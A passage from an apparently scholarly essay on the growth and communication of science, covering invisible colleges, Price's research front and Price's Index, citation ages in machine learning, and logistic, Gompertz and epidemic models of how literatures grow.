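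The argument depends on the assumptions that time for contact stays scarce however easy messages become to send, and that researchers prefer colleagues who resemble them. Price also made the first assumption when he limited an invisible college to about a hundred people. The second may not always hold, since someone who wants variety could use the same technology to find ten people in ten different fields. The BITNET studies do not show which preference is stronger, because they recorded where co-authors worked and how prestigious their universities were, but not how similar their interests were.

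#### David's model of a research network

In *Communication Norms and the Collective Cognitive Performance of 'Invisible Colleges'* (1997), the economist Paul David asked how communication affects what an invisible college comes to believe. He treated researchers as points in a network, each in contact with a few others. Researchers hold opinions about a scientific claim and revise them partly in line with their contacts' opinions. David based this on the voter model, a standard model in probability theory.

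In the simplest version, suppose ten researchers are all in touch with one another and seven accept a claim. At each step, a randomly chosen researcher copies the opinion of a randomly chosen colleague.

1. The number who accept the claim rises if chance picks a doubter who copies a believer. The probability is 3/10 × 7/9 = 21/90.
2. It falls if chance picks a believer who copies a doubter. The probability is 7/10 × 3/9 = 21/90.
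3. A rise and a fall are equally likely, so the number drifts up and down until it reaches ten or zero. The probability that all ten end up accepting the claim is 7/10, the proportion who accepted it at the start.

The group always agrees eventually, but its agreement is not evidence that the claim is true. David therefore added experimental evidence, which pushes opinions towards the truth, though imperfectly.

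Openness inside the group affects whether it can agree. If the ten researchers belong to two laboratories of five that never talk, each will settle the matter separately. With four believers in one laboratory and three in the other, the probability that they end up with opposite opinions is

(0.8 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.44.

In the simple model, communication between the laboratories would remove this possibility, but all ten could still agree on something false.

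Once everyone in a group agrees, copying cannot change anyone's mind, so a correction has to come from new evidence or from a newcomer with a different opinion. David therefore links a group's performance in the short run to openness among its members, and in the long run to openness to a varied membership. An exclusive group whose members share everything will agree quickly but may stay wrong, while a group that admits anyone but shares little may never agree.

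*Cooperation, Creativity and Closure in Scientific Research Networks* (David 2012) presents a later version of the model, in which a network's size depends on how well it works. A network whose members share freely produces more new ideas and attracts more recruits. The model has two stable outcomes, a large, open and creative network and a small, more closed one. A fairly small change in policy can tip the first into the second. David calls the model highly simplified. It suggests that a network can have one of the two kinds of openness without the other, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens.

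### Public forums

A public forum such as LessWrong should be the most favourable case for the hypothesis. Anyone can follow the discussion as it happens, without knowing the participants or waiting for a journal. It offers more than the Information Exchange Groups did, because outsiders can read the arguments as well as the papers.

But an open forum also gives researchers more to read, and the volume of reading was Price's main reason for expecting invisible colleges to form. Suppose a researcher has time for 20 posts a week. If the forum publishes 20, she can read them all, and a newcomer's post gets the same attention as anyone else's. If it publishes 400, she can read only one in twenty, and she will probably choose by the author's name, other readers' votes or a friend's recommendation, all of which favour people who already have a reputation.

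Moderators add another filter when they decide who may post and what appears on the front page. This gives a few people influence over what the rest read, a mild form of the power that journal editors had over the exchange groups. Moderators may choose well, and a forum without moderation could be useless.

Some of the exchange may also stay private. An author can send a draft to five colleagues and rewrite it after they object, before posting it. The public sees the finished argument and the replies, but not the conversation in which the author chose the problem or dropped the weakest claims. If the same people regularly comment on one another's drafts, they could form an invisible college even though all their results are public. An outsider would read the work sooner than in a journal, but later than the five colleagues and without a chance to influence it.

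Of the four outcomes, the evidence is strongest for access and new collaborations. Free papers find more readers, and email led to more joint work, though mostly among researchers who were already near a leading group. The evidence on productivity is mixed, with the clearest gains among women and scientists at mid-ranked universities. There is little sign that any of these technologies changed who is listened to, and the rise in journal standing among scientists at the top universities is evidence against such a change. The data in the BITNET studies of scientists' papers end by 1993 and Evans's data end in 2005, so they cannot settle the question for forums. A forum could test it by hiding authors' names from a random half of its readers and comparing which posts each half reads and answers.

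## The research front and how fast a field uses its recent papers

Getting a colleague's draft a year early helps mainly in fields where researchers build on recent work. If they drew just as readily on papers from thirty years ago, an outsider with a good library would be at little disadvantage. Price measured how much scientists prefer recent papers by counting references in Garfield's citation index for 1961, and published the results in *Science* in July 1965.

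### Citing without regard to age

Price first worked out what would happen if authors ignored the age of the papers they cited. They would still cite recent papers more often than old ones, because a growing literature contains more of them. Suppose the literature doubles every 13.5 years and 1,000 papers appear this year. Then 500 appeared 13.5 years ago and 250 appeared 27 years ago. If every paper is equally likely to be cited, the number of citations to each year's papers also halves with every 13.5 years of age.

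Citations to papers from before the First World War followed this pattern closely. Price concluded that an old paper's chance of being cited hardly changes as it ages. Scientists published less during each world war, and the papers from those years together received about half the expected number of citations. This supports his view that the number of citations to old papers reflects how many of those papers exist.

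A five-year-old paper received about four times as many citations as this baseline, and a paper two and a half years old received about six times as many. Papers newer than that received fewer, because other authors had not yet had time to notice them. Price called this preference for recent papers "immediacy" and called the recent papers that attract these citations the "research front".

Price also sketched the links in a small field with 100 old papers and seven new ones. The new papers contain 91 references. Ten go to papers outside the field, 50 go to 50 different old papers, and the remaining 31 go to ten old papers, which are the front. In his other article of that year, on regular patterns, he wrote that citations to the front halve with every two or three years of a paper's age. These citations form the clumps of about 100 authors that he identified with invisible colleges.

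### How Price arrived at half

Of every 100 references, Price attributed about 70 to citing without regard to age, spread over everything ever published. The other 30 were the recent excess, and half of these went to papers between one and six years old. He then considered two possibilities:

1. If every paper has the same mix of references, the excess makes up 30% of each reference list.
2. If half of all papers cite without regard to age, the other half must contain the whole excess, which then makes up 60% of their references.

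Price guessed that the truth lay between the two possibilities, and so estimated that about half of all references are tight links to recent work. But the excess is 30% of all references under both possibilities, so "about half" could describe only the papers that cite the front.

Price's figures also conflict. About 15 of the 70 evenly spread references would go to papers between one and six years old. Adding the 15 from the excess makes 30, or twice the baseline, but Price reported that papers in the middle of this range received four to six times the baseline. If those multiples are right, the excess is roughly half of all references, so his estimate may be better than the argument he gave for it.

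### N-rays

Price's clearest example of a research front was the literature on N-rays, a kind of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot announced in the early 1900s but that does not exist. According to *Derek Price's Puzzles* (Griffith, 1988), this literature began with Blondlot's announcement and ended with a letter to *Nature* explaining the laboratory errors behind his claim, followed by a few papers that their authors could not withdraw in time. It came to 200 papers, so Price could examine the field from beginning to end.

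Price numbered a field's papers in order of publication and drew a grid with a dot wherever a later paper cited an earlier one. Most of the dots fell in a narrow band, because each paper mainly cited the 30 to 50 papers just before it. Reviews appeared as long lines of dots, because they cited papers from the field's whole history. Price thought a field needs a new review after every 30 or 40 papers, to replace the earlier papers that researchers have lost sight of.

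The field's small size exaggerates the effect. The fiftieth paper could cite only 49 earlier ones, so most of its references would have been recent even if they had been picked at random. Later papers are better evidence. When the 200th was written, the latest 40 papers made up only a fifth of the literature, so if half of its references were to those 40, that would show a real preference for recent work.

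Price proposed that a research front distinguishes science from other scholarship. N-ray research met that test, because its researchers kept up with the latest papers, built on them and reviewed the field regularly. A research front therefore shows that researchers are responding to one another's recent work, but it is not evidence that the work is correct.

The N-ray front is also easier to describe by the number of papers in it than by their age. If researchers always keep up with the latest 40 papers, those papers go back four years in an area with ten new papers a year, but less than five months in an area with 100. As an area grows, its references can therefore become younger even if researchers don't change how they read.

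### Price's Index

In 1970, Price proposed a simpler measure, now called Price's Index. It is the percentage of references that are no more than five years old. Suppose a paper published in 1970 has ten references, dated 1969, 1968, 1968, 1967, 1966, 1965, 1961, 1955, 1938 and 1905. Six are no more than five years old, so its Price's Index is 60%.

Wouters (1999), in *The Citation Culture*, gives the values that Price found in 162 journals, along with his estimates for two extreme cases:

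| Literature | Price's Index |
|---|---|
| Research front only, with no older archive (estimate) | 75–80% |
| Physics and biochemistry | 60–70% |
| Social sciences | around 42% |
| No immediacy (estimate) | 22–39% |
| Humanities | 10–30% |

The estimate for a pure research front fits the rate at which citations to the front decline. If the number of citations halves with every two and a half years of a paper's age, 75% of citations go to papers no more than five years old.

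Price thought the index ranked fields from hard science through soft science to what he called nonscience. Henk Moed later found significant differences among the natural sciences themselves, and Wouters considers Price's ranking an oversimplification. Wouters also calculated the index for *Scientometrics*, a journal Price helped to edit and hoped would establish a "relatively hard" social science. The journal's index averaged about 42% from 1978 to 1992, the same as Price's figure for the social sciences, and did not trend upward.

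Citing old classics can also lower a field's index, even if its researchers quickly take up new work. *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior* (2012) therefore uses a modified index, which divides the number of references from the last five years by the number from the last ten. In the made-up list, this is six out of seven, or 86%. Leaving out the 1905 reference would raise Price's Index from 60% to 67% but would not change the modified index.

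### Growth can look like immediacy

A fast-growing literature also has more recent papers to cite. In a hypothetical example, authors in two fields choose references at random from everything published so far. Each field had 1,000 papers five years ago and has always grown at a constant rate.

| | Growth of 5% a year | Growth of 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Papers five years ago | 1,000 | 1,000 |
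| Papers now | 1,276 | 2,488 |
| Papers from the last five years | 276 | 1,488 |
| Price's Index | 22% | 60% |

The second field scores as high as physics, although its authors have no preference for recent papers. The modified index reduces but does not remove this problem, since the two fields would score 56% and 71%.

If a literature grows by 10% a year and its papers cite earlier ones at random, its Price's Index is 38%. Price's range of 22 to 39% for a literature without immediacy therefore corresponds to growth of roughly 5 to 10% a year. The social sciences, at around 42%, are only slightly above that range. If their literature was growing by 10% a year, they had almost no research front.

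Price noted that part of the excess he found in 1961 might be due to faster growth since the First World War. Griffith later found that, for papers up to about 50 years old, citations fall by around 10% with each additional year of age. He attributed about half of this decline to growth, which still leaves a substantial preference for recent work.

Griffith also suspected that immediacy was fairly new. In physics journals of the 1920s, citations to papers from 1905 and 1910 did not decline over the decade.

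The index can also fall as a field accumulates a large older literature. *A diachronic study of historiography* (2018) found this in social and economic history, using a version of the index that counts references up to ten years old. The index was relatively high in the 1950s to 1970s and then fell rapidly.

### References in machine learning

Reference lists in artificial intelligence have become much younger since 2013. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, analysed about 300,000 papers in 15 fields from a large preprint server, where NLP stands for natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The table gives their figures for six fields, with average growth rates calculated from the number of papers submitted in 2013 and 2022.

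| Field | Growth in submissions per year | Mean age of references, 2013 | Mean age of references, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | 47% | 10.9 years | 6.2 years |
| Computer vision | 41% | 9.5 years | 5.9 years |
| Machine learning | 39% | 10.9 years | 7.6 years |
| Computer networking | 6% | 7.3 years | 6.8 years |
| Partial differential equations | 7% | 14.9 years | 17.2 years |
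| Particle physics | 1% | 10.3 years | 13.7 years |

Nguyen and Eger argue that growth explains the trend in the age of references. References became younger in the three fields that grew fastest and older in mathematics and particle physics, which grew slowly.

But growth cannot explain all the differences between fields. Networking and partial differential equations grew at nearly the same rate, yet by 2022 their references differed in age by more than ten years. Networking researchers seem to need old papers less than mathematicians do. Their references were also younger than those in machine learning, which grew several times as fast, so networking is a better example of immediacy than machine learning.

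Submissions to a preprint server can also exaggerate growth, because researchers may start posting papers there that they would previously have published only elsewhere. Submissions to the main conference on natural language processing rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, or about 20% a year, less than half the rate on the server. Nguyen and Eger cite an earlier finding that more than 60% of references in the field are to papers from the previous five years. How much of this is due to growth alone depends heavily on how fast the field grew before 2013. If the literature had always grown by 20% a year, random citing would give almost exactly this figure. If it grew by only 5% a year before 2013, random citing would give about 39%, and the remainder would be real immediacy.

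Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, dispute the growth explanation, using a sample from a database of about 240 million papers in all fields. The share of references more than ten years old has fallen from its peak by 12.8% in natural language processing and by 5.5% in machine learning. They tried to remove the effect of growth by dividing the mean age of references by the logarithm of the number of papers, and still found a decline.

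This adjustment does not work as intended. If a field grew from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 while the mean age of its references stayed at ten years, the adjusted figure would fall by 25%. The adjustment uses only the size of a literature, but under random citing, the age of references depends on how fast the literature is growing.

Other results from Wahle and colleagues are better evidence against the growth explanation. In computer science, years with more papers tended to have older references from 2000 to 2010 (a correlation of 0.62) but younger ones from 2010 to 2020 (−0.54). Something besides the number of papers must also have changed. They suggest that preprints, which make new work available immediately, probably contributed.

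Where researchers publish also affects the average age of their references. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) found that references in natural language processing averaged 7.2 years old in journal articles and 5.9 in conference papers. A field that moves from journals to conferences could therefore appear to speed up even if its ideas stay useful for just as long.

Reference lists have also become much longer since Price's time, when a paper had about 15 references. According to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), the average at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rose from about 11 in 1987 to about 61 in 2022. With 61 references, an author could cite an entire research front the size of the N-ray one and still cite the classics. If most of the added references are to recent papers, Price's Index rises even though authors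 cite as many old papers as before.

A mean citation age of around six years is not unusual for a science. *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review* found an average of 6.2 years for citations among papers in one family of physics journals. That figure excludes citations to journals outside that family, so the comparison is rough.

The evidence of immediacy is stronger for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares papers on these models with papers on evaluation metrics, an older area of research that measures the quality of a system's output. In 2025, references in reward-model papers averaged 3.6 years old, and 62% were less than two years old. For evaluation metrics, the figures were 5.0 years and 47%. If reward-model researchers cited papers at random, regardless of age, the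 literature would have to grow by about 63% a year to produce the 62% share. Unless it has grown that fast, these researchers prefer recent papers.

Researchers on reward models may cite mostly recent papers because new results quickly make older ones obsolete, or because they do not know the older work. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* treats the recent references as a sign of both, but their age cannot show which reason matters more. To find out, someone would have to read the older papers on evaluation metrics and check whether they already solve problems that reward model researchers are still working on.

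## The logistic curve and what it can predict

A literature that grows by 63% a year doubles about every 17 months, and no research area can keep that up for long. The logistic curve is the simplest description of growth that starts exponentially and slows as it approaches a limit. Price applied it to science as a whole, and Crane applied it to single research areas. Merton and Garfield thought this S-shaped curve deserved more attention than the exponential growth for which Price's book is better known.

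### The equation

The logistic curve comes from a single equation:

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K).

P is the number of papers published so far, t is the time in years, and dP/dt is the rate at which new papers appear. K is the ceiling on P, and r is the growth rate while P is still tiny compared with K.

The bracket is the fraction of the ceiling that remains unused. Without it, the equation would describe exponential growth. When P is 1% of K, the bracket is 0.99 and makes almost no difference. When P is half of K, the literature grows at half its original percentage rate, and as P approaches K, growth slows to a stop.

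The solution gives the total at any time:

P(t) = K / (1 + ((K − P₀)/P₀) × e^(−rt)),

where P₀ is the number of papers at the start and e is about 2.718.

Suppose a research area starts with 10 papers and has a ceiling of 1,000, with r = 0.2. Because growth compounds continuously, this rate amounts to about 22% a year, or a doubling time of roughly three and a half years.

| Year | Total papers | New papers per year | Growth rate (r × bracket) |
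|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 10 | 69 | 13 | 19% |
| 20 | 355 | 46 | 13% |
| 23 | 501 | 50 | 10% |
| 30 | 803 | 32 | 4% |
| 40 | 968 | 6 | 1% |

The inflection point comes in year 23, when the total reaches half the ceiling.

### Total papers and papers per year

In the example, the number of papers published per year peaks at the inflection point and then falls. By year 30 it has dropped by more than a third, but a plot of the total number of papers still shows a growing literature.

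If the number of papers per year follows a logistic curve, annual output rises to a plateau, and the cumulative total then keeps growing in a straight line with no ceiling. Calling a literature "logistic" therefore means little unless we know whether the term refers to the annual count or the cumulative total.

Price (1951), in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, plotted cumulative totals because they smooth out random variation between years. One of his two examples was the mathematics of determinants and matrices. Its literature doubled every 11.8 years until 1880, as if it had started from a single paper in 1760. His formula gives a total of about 1,160 papers by 1880. After that, the total grew in a straight line, at roughly the rate it had reached in 1880.

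A logistic curve fits this field's total poorly. Such a curve is nearly straight around its middle, because yearly output stays within 16% of its peak while the total climbs from 30% to 70% of the ceiling. At this field's early growth rate, that stretch would last only about 29 years, but Price's straight line ran for some 70 years, until the end of the 1940s, apart from a gap during the Second World War. A plateau in yearly output describes the line better. The data are uneven, though, because Price used one mathematician's history of the subject up to 1919, abstract journals after 1930 and a guess for the years between.

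Price's explanation was that the research front had moved elsewhere and left a constant number of people working on determinants. This matters for Crane's claim that literatures grow linearly where researchers have little personal contact, because a constant number of authors who each write at a steady rate will produce linear growth however much they talk to one another.

Almost any smooth curve also appears to fit running totals well, because each year's papers remain in every later total and the totals never fall. In *Revisiting De Solla Price*, Teli and Dutta (2020) collected 198 articles about the growth of various literatures, published from 1913 to 2018, and fitted a fourth-degree polynomial to their running total. The curve accounts for 99.8% of the variation, but this close fit doesn't guarantee that it makes sense outside those years. If we extend it, the total begins to shrink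 around 2060. Even within the period it covers, the curve gives a total of minus four articles for 1913.

### Price's forecast of saturation

Price warned that unchecked growth would turn every human being into a scientist. In a passage from his 1963 book, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*, he wrote that growth by another factor of 100 would mean two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. He concluded that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away.

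Growth by a factor of 100 takes about 6.6 doublings, which is 66 years if science doubles every ten years and 100 years if it doubles every fifteen. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books put trained scientific workers at about 2% of the labour force. At those rates, science would employ everyone in 56 to 85 years if the labour force stayed the same size.

This proves that growth must eventually slow down, but not when it will, or that it will follow a logistic curve. Growth could slow in several steps, or become linear, as it did for determinants. In a 1963 passage that Pendlebury quotes, Price himself called it only "just possible" that science was coming to the end of its adolescence.

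Two years later, Price was more definite, writing that the change from free to saturated growth takes about three doubling times, whatever the ceiling. He dated the start of the slowdown in the most developed countries to about 1950, so he expected a "virtual breakdown" of the old pattern 30 to 45 years later, between 1980 and 1995.

The logistic equation shows why the size of the ceiling drops out of the calculation. As long as growth follows the curve, the ratio of papers already published to papers still to come doubles in every doubling time. Three doublings take it from 1:8 to 1:1, so the total goes from a ninth of the ceiling to half of it. At that point the literature grows at half its original rate. If this is what Price meant by a breakdown, it would have been a marked slowdown but not a halt.

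#### What happened afterwards

Publication counts from four large databases show no such slowdown worldwide. The total literature doubled about every 18.7 years between 1881 and 1952, and every 14 or so between 1952 and 2018. An exponential curve fits the totals since the seventeenth century better than a logistic one, although the growth rate has changed several times. For example, the literature grew by 2.9% a year until the early nineteenth century and by 5.6% a year during the industrial revolution.

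Milojević, in a chapter for the OECD, also found that the number of papers indexed in the Web of Science grew roughly exponentially from 1900 to 2020, though at varying rates. Growth was fastest just after the Second World War, when output doubled in nine years. When growth slows to its usual rate after such a boom, it can look as if it is nearing a ceiling, which may be part of what Price saw.

A single developed country is a fairer test of his forecast than world totals, because he expected developing countries to keep world science growing at its usual rate. Britain's output had not come close to levelling off by 1995. Its total publications grew by 6.8% a year until 1959, by 8.7% from then until 1983, and by 6.4% from 1983 to 2016. The last rate is lower, but still well above the 3.7% a year between the 1840s and the 1920s.

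In *The Big Crunch*, Goodstein (1994) took the opposite view and argued that the exponential expansion of science had ended around 1970. His claim could be consistent with the growth recorded in databases. Countries can stop adding posts and money at the old rate while the number of papers continues to rise, because scientists elsewhere publish more or because databases include more journals. A change in yearly output also shows up slowly in the cumulative total. If a literature has been growing by 5% a year and its yearly output then stops rising, the total is still growing by more than 3% a year a decade later.

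Price's forecast of saturation in publications has therefore failed so far on its timing. His argument that growth cannot continue forever is unaffected.

### Crane's four stages

In *Invisible Colleges*, Crane divided the logistic growth of a research area into four stages. She matched each stage with a state of knowledge, described partly in Kuhn's terms, and a form of social organization.

| Stage | State of knowledge | Social organization |
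|---|---|---|
| Founding ideas | A new paradigm appears | Little or none |
| Rapid growth | Researchers work within the paradigm | Groups of collaborators, linked by an invisible college |
| Slowing | They have solved the main problems, and results that do not fit begin to appear | More specialization and more controversy |
| Decline | The ideas are exhausted or in crisis | Members leave |

Invisible colleges exist mainly during the stage of rapid growth. At the beginning there are too few people to need one, and later the specialists have less in common. In this scheme, decline means fewer active members and fewer papers published each year. On a plot of cumulative papers, it appears only as a flattening of the curve.

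Crane attributed the S-shape to ideas spreading from person to person. A 1969 study of sociology by Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer offers some support. The most widely used innovations seemed to spread through personal influence, and they did so only if highly visible scientists were associated with them. In the last decade of activity, researchers produced fewer innovations and adopted fewer of those that appeared, which looks like the slowing and decline in Crane's scheme. Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer read this as possible evidence of growing resistance to new ideas, but the later ideas may have been less useful.

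The stages are harder to locate than to describe, because a logistic curve is smooth and has no natural dividing point except its inflection point. A test of the scheme has to date the stages from publications alone, since using an active invisible college as the sign of rapid growth would make the argument circular.

Warren Hagstrom raised a related difficulty in his review of the book. Crane suggested that an area needs networks of productive scientists to grow, but Hagstrom pointed out that a weakly organized area may just have been studied very early or very late in its growth. A defender of the scheme can therefore always say that an area without an invisible college is at the wrong stage to have one.

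### Whether her curves were logistic

Hagstrom objected mainly to the curves. In the review, which Chubin quotes at length, he called Crane's theory too simple and wrote that her results "lend scant support" to the idea that science typically grows logistically. He thought linear or exponential curves fitted most of her graphs of publications and authors just as well.

That could happen even if every area she looked at grew logistically. In the example of an area with a ceiling of 1,000 papers, growth is almost indistinguishable from exponential for the first ten years and almost linear around the inflection point. Only a series that includes both the early acceleration and the later slowing can show the full S. Most research areas are too young for this when people study them, or have too few papers for the bends to stand out.

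Later research has not done much to answer Hagstrom. The 198 articles that Teli and Dutta collected report 214 growth patterns in more than 50 subjects:

| Pattern | Share of the 214 |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 35% |
| Irregular | 31% |
| Logistic | 15% |
| Linear | 9% |
| Power law | 5% |
| Other, including declining literatures | about 6% |

Teli and Dutta add the exponential and logistic results and conclude that about half support Price, since a logistic curve begins exponentially. That is generous, because exponential growth is not evidence of a future ceiling, even though it is consistent with one. Only the 15% that are logistic, about 32 cases, show the slowing that Price and Crane predicted. The results also come from many authors using different methods, some of whom may have tried only one kind of curve. The collection shows that the logistic curve is one common pattern among several,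 which is no reason to assume in advance that a literature will follow it.

#### Which papers to count

According to Chubin's summary, the sociologists Gilbert and Woolgar (1974) asked in *The Quantitative Study of Science* what counts as a meaningful slice of the literature. Research areas have no inherent boundaries, so the shape of a growth curve depends on which papers the investigator includes, and more data would not remove this problem.

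Suppose a group of sociologists begins by studying how farmers adopt new seeds and gradually turns to how doctors adopt new drugs.

| Five-year period | Papers on farmers | Papers on doctors | All papers on adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 5 | 10 | 70 | 80 |

The cumulative number of papers on farmers rises from 10 to 30, 60, 80 and 90, an S-curve close to its ceiling. The cumulative number of all papers on adoption rises from 10 to 30, 70, 130 and 210, and is still accelerating. The people and their methods are the same in both counts, but an investigator who counted only the papers on farmers would report an area in decline, while one who counted all the papers on adoption would report an area in its stage of rapid growth.

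Price had seen the problem more than twenty years earlier. He wrote in a 1951 article that the difference between exponential and linear growth might be "created artificially" by drawing boundaries across a continuous body of knowledge. His remedy was to use long-running bibliographies whose compilers had thought about the boundaries and had not changed their rules much over time. This keeps rule changes from bending the curve, but it does not help with the choice between farmers and adoption in general, since a compiler could apply either definition consistently for decades.

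Crane did not directly answer either objection in her 1989 account of the book. The later studies she cited there in her support included a 1975 article by Michael Mulkay with Gilbert and Woolgar. Gilbert and Woolgar, then, objected more to the curves than to the idea that research areas form networks.

An analyst can define the boundary of a research area in several reasonable ways and check whether the growth curve bends under all of them. If it does, growth has probably slowed, but if it bends only under the narrowest definition, researchers may have moved to a closely related problem.

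### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Forecasting is harder than describing the past, because a forecaster has to estimate the ceiling before the literature gets near it. The following table compares three areas that all start with 10 papers and r = 0.2.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 10 | 69 | 73 | 74 |
| 20 | 355 | 518 | 546 |
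| 30 | 803 | 2,877 | 4,034 |

After ten years, two areas whose final sizes differ by a factor of ten are only four papers apart. If papers appear independently and at random, a total of about 70 would vary by around eight (the square root of 70) through chance alone, which is twice the gap between the two areas. By year 30 the two are easy to tell apart, but by then the smaller area has published 80% of all the papers it ever will.

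The table also shows why short forecasts are easier than long ones. The ceiling hardly affects growth in the first ten years, so a forecaster can ignore it. In 1951 Price estimated that a scientific library would be a little under four times as large in twenty years. The total literature of the physical and technical sciences, which such a library would have to keep up with, has grown by about 6% a year since 1945, which makes it 3.2 times as large after twenty years. Price's estimate was close for a simple exponential forecast, and a good deal better than his later attempt to predict when growth would break down.

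#### Estimating the ceiling from three points

In principle, three counts are enough to calculate K exactly. Take the total at three equally spaced times and let x = 1/P for each, so that x₀, x₁ and x₂ are one divided by the first, second and third totals. Turning the logistic solution upside down gives

x = 1/K + (a term that shrinks by the same factor in every interval).

The distance between x and 1/K therefore shrinks by the same proportion from x₀ to x₁ as from x₁ to x₂, which means that

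(x₁ − 1/K)² = (x₀ − 1/K)(x₂ − 1/K).

Multiplying this out and solving for 1/K gives

1/K = (x₀x₂ − x₁²) / (x₀ + x₂ − 2x₁).

For the area with a ceiling of 1,000, the exact totals in years 0, 5 and 10 are 10, 26.72 and 69.45, and the formula returns 1,000 from these values. But actual paper counts are whole numbers, and rounding the totals to 10, 27 and 69 lowers the estimate to 521, about half the true value.

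This happens because the numerator is the difference between x₀x₂ and x₁². In pure exponential growth the two are equal, so 1/K is zero and there is no ceiling. In early logistic growth they are almost equal, and the whole estimate depends on the small difference. In the next table, the first two counts stay at 10 and 27, and the third increases by one paper at a time.

| Papers in year 10 | Estimated ceiling |
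|---|---|
| 69 | 521 |
| 70 | 708 |
| 71 | 1,090 |
| 72 | 2,322 |
| 73 | None (the formula gives a negative number) |

Four papers separate an area that will stop at about 500 papers from one with no apparent limit. Someone could easily miss that many in a search, or add them by accepting a few borderline cases. The area whose ceiling really is 10,000 has totals of 10, 27 and 73 after rounding, so the formula cannot estimate its ceiling.

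Later counts make the estimate much more reliable. In years 3, 13 and 23, the area with a ceiling of 1,000 has 18, 120 and 501 papers. From these counts, the formula estimates a ceiling of 986. If the last count is 5% too high, the estimate rises to 1,128. In the early data, an error of about the same percentage (72 papers instead of 69) more than quadruples the estimate.

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis examined the same problem for fits that use many points. They fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data with random errors. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence.

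The rule is useful but hard to apply, because whether the data cover half of the curve depends on the ceiling, which the forecaster is trying to estimate. The best independent sign of the halfway point is a peak in papers per year, but it takes several years of lower output to tell whether the literature has peaked or just had a bad year. The simulations also assumed that growth was logistic and measured only the effect of random errors around that curve, so the true uncertainty is larger for a literature that may follow another curve or whose boundaries are open to dispute.

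### Gompertz and other curves

The logistic curve is symmetric, so growth slows after the inflection point exactly as it sped up before. There is no obvious reason for research areas to grow this way. The chapter *Publication growth in science* mentions several alternatives that others have proposed since Price, and notes that none has won general acceptance.

The Gompertz curve, which also has a fixed ceiling, is one of the best known. Its equation is

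dP/dt = rP × ln(K/P),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The percentage growth rate starts to fall noticeably from the beginning, and yearly output peaks when the total reaches K/e, or about 37% of the ceiling. After the peak, output declines more slowly than it rose, so more than 60% of the papers are still to come.

Suppose that yearly output in an area peaks when the cumulative total is 500 papers. If growth is logistic, the area is halfway to its final total of 1,000 papers. If growth follows a Gompertz curve, the final total will be about 1,360. The choice of curve changes the forecast by more than a third, even though the peak has passed and the count is accurate.

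Gompertz curves make up only about 1% of the patterns in Teli and Dutta's collection. This share may reflect which curves researchers tried more than which would have fitted. To tell a Gompertz curve from a logistic one, researchers would need to follow yearly output well past its peak and see whether it falls as quickly as it rose.

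## Epidemic models of how ideas spread

The logistic and Gompertz curves describe how a literature grows but not what its researchers do. Crane attributed the growth to ideas spreading from person to person, as many diseases do. Epidemic models express this as equations, in which the shape of the curve follows from how often people pass an idea on and how long they keep working on it.

### Susceptible, infected and removed researchers

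| In an epidemic | In a research area |
|---|---|
| Susceptible person | Someone who could take up the idea but has not |
| Infected person | An adherent, who works on the idea and can pass it on |
| Removed person | A former adherent who has stopped working on it |
| Contact | A conversation, a course, a shared draft or, in some versions, a published paper |
| Recovery | Loss of interest, a change of subject or retirement |

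The SIR model takes its name from the numbers of susceptible (S), infected (I) and removed (R) people. In a closed population of N people, which nobody joins or leaves,

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI.

β is the number of people one adherent recruits per year when nearly everyone is still susceptible. As the idea spreads, more of an adherent's contacts are with people who already know it, so recruitment falls in proportion to S/N. γ is the rate at which adherents leave.

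Factoring I out of the second equation gives dI/dt = I(βS/N − γ), so the number of adherents grows only while S/N is greater than γ/β. At the start S/N is almost 1, so an idea can spread only if β is greater than γ. The ratio β/γ is the reproduction number, R₀. If it is below 1, each adherent recruits less than one replacement on average, and the idea dies out.

Suppose each adherent recruits 0.6 people a year at first and 20% of adherents leave each year. The average adherent stays for five years and recruits three people, so R₀ is 3. The table follows a population of 1,000 that starts with ten adherents. The last column shows what would happen if nobody left.

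| Year | Adherents | Former adherents | Ever recruited | Adherents if nobody leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 65 | 30 | 95 | 169 |
| 10 | 240 | 175 | 415 | 803 |
| 15 | 290 | 463 | 753 | 988 |
| 20 | 179 | 700 | 879 | 999 |
| 30 | 41 | 891 | 932 | 1,000 |

The number of adherents peaks at about 300 in year 13, when a third of the population is still susceptible. It then falls because each adherent recruits, on average, less than one replacement before leaving.

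To find how many people the idea eventually reaches, divide the first equation by the third, which gives dS/dR = −R₀S/N. If the idea starts with very few adherents, the solution is S/N = e^(−R₀R/N). At the end there are no adherents left, so the share of people never recruited, s, satisfies

s = e^(−R₀(1−s)).

For R₀ = 3, s is about 0.06, so about 94% of the population eventually takes up the idea. For R₀ = 1.5, only 58% does. The formula can also be used to calculate R₀ from the final share, as Frozen Evolution's *The spreading of memes is governed by the same laws* points out. An idea that stopped spreading after reaching 70% of a population had an R₀ of about 1.7.

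#### Which assumptions give a logistic curve

If nobody leaves, γ is zero and everyone who is not an adherent is susceptible. The second equation then becomes dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N), the logistic equation with a ceiling of N. Here N is the number of people who could take up the idea, which is more informative than a ceiling fitted to a curve.

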